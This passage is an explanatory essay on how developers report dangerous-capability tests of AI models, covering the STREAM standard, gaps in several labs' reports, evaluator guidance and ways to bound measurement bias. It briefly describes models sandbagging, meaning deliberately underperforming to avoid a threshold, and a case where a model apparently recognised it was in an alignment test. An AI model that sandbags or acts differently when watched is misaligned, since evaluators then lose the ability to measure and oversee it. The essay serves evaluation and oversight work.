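Outsiders can look for bias only if a report describes how the evaluators reached their result. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists 28 criteria that a developer's report should meet. The report should state which model version the developer tested, which safeguards were on, how the developer elicited the model's ability, and how human experts performed. It should also state what would falsify the developer's conclusion and whether the developer registered this in advance. If details are too hazardous to publish, developers can show them to an independent body, which then vouches for them.

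McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) stress that the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* measures how well developers report their tests. A developer could score perfectly by fully describing a poor test, but readers could then see its faults.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three analysts graded the report separately, then all three analysts settled any disagreements. The companies could then object. Of the 23 criteria counted, eight were met in full by at least one report, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the remaining seven, which included providing example questions, full details of elicitation, and conditions that would falsify the conclusion.

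OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least in part for one test of laboratory protocols, while Google's met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Google compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and perhaps matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

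All three reports came out before STREAM, so these results are a baseline and can't show whether developers comply with the standard. The analysts chose reports that were already among the most detailed, which probably makes the industry's reporting look better than it is. They had also helped write STREAM and may have favoured its criteria. Repeating the analysis on 2026 reports, with analysts who had no part in writing the standard, would address both the date and the conflict of interest.

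Missing falsification conditions also matter outside biology. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers publish about their tests. It reports that Anthropic tested hacking ability using 23 private challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, but had no formal threshold for cyber ability in its policy. Without one, readers could not tell which result would have changed the company's decision.

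The international network's July 2026 document, *Best Practice*, gives third-party evaluators a procedure in which they define what they want to measure, choose tests that fit, do small trial runs and keep full records. They also document every prompt change and discarded setting, which would let a reader spot a result chosen from many attempts. But the document covers only automatically graded tests. It leaves out agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results, all of which decisions about dangerous capabilities often depend on. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

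Under OpenAI's guidance, which does cover agents, evaluators should state the claim they are testing, the scaffold and budget they used, and how they checked for cheating, refusals, leaked questions, faulty tasks and sandbagging. If a score is still rising at the largest budget, they should call it a lower bound. In one AISI hacking exercise, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the larger budget.

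Reporting such checks can reveal a weakness that the score alone does not show. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but its reasoning showed signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those runs and in none of the comparison runs. Readers who saw only the scores would have been more confident in the model's honesty than the evidence supports.

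The guidance is less helpful on biases that come from developers. OpenAI's list of hazards covers the model and the test, but not who pays the evaluator or who chooses the scope. It also doesn't recommend preregistration or blinded grading.

### If some bias always remains

Evaluators can reach reliable conclusions without removing all bias. They often only need to know which side of a threshold a model is on, and a biased measurement can show that if the bias is small enough.

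Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of tasks. The evaluators have good reason to believe that better elicitation would add at most 15 points and that leaked questions added at most 5. Ignoring random error, the true figure is between 35% and 55%. If the threshold is 60%, the model is below it despite both biases. If the threshold is 50%, the model could be above or below it, but the evaluators know to work on elicitation next, because only better elicitation could raise the score above 50%.

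Evaluators can sometimes draw a conclusion from the direction of a bias without knowing its size. If they give a model more attempts than any attacker could make and it still fails, a shortage of attempts can't explain the failure. But a success under these conditions doesn't show that the model would succeed for an attacker, because the extra attempts may have produced it.

Evaluators can also combine measurements with opposite biases. Written virology tests probably overstate how much practical help a novice gets from a model, while a laboratory trial of old models probably understates what newer ones offer. If both kinds of measurement put a model below the threshold, the conclusion is stronger than if only one did. If they disagree, the true value may lie anywhere between them. Averaging the two results would be right only if the biases were equally large, which evaluators rarely know.

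This defence fails if all the evaluators share a false assumption. The 15-point limit in the example assumes that the model was trying. If it was holding back and could solve 80% of the tasks, the range of 35% to 55% is wrong, and a second team with the same belief would make the same mistake. Evaluators can test the assumption with exercises like the auditing game. If they can't support it, they can only defend a range of 35% to 100%, so they can't show that the model is below either threshold.
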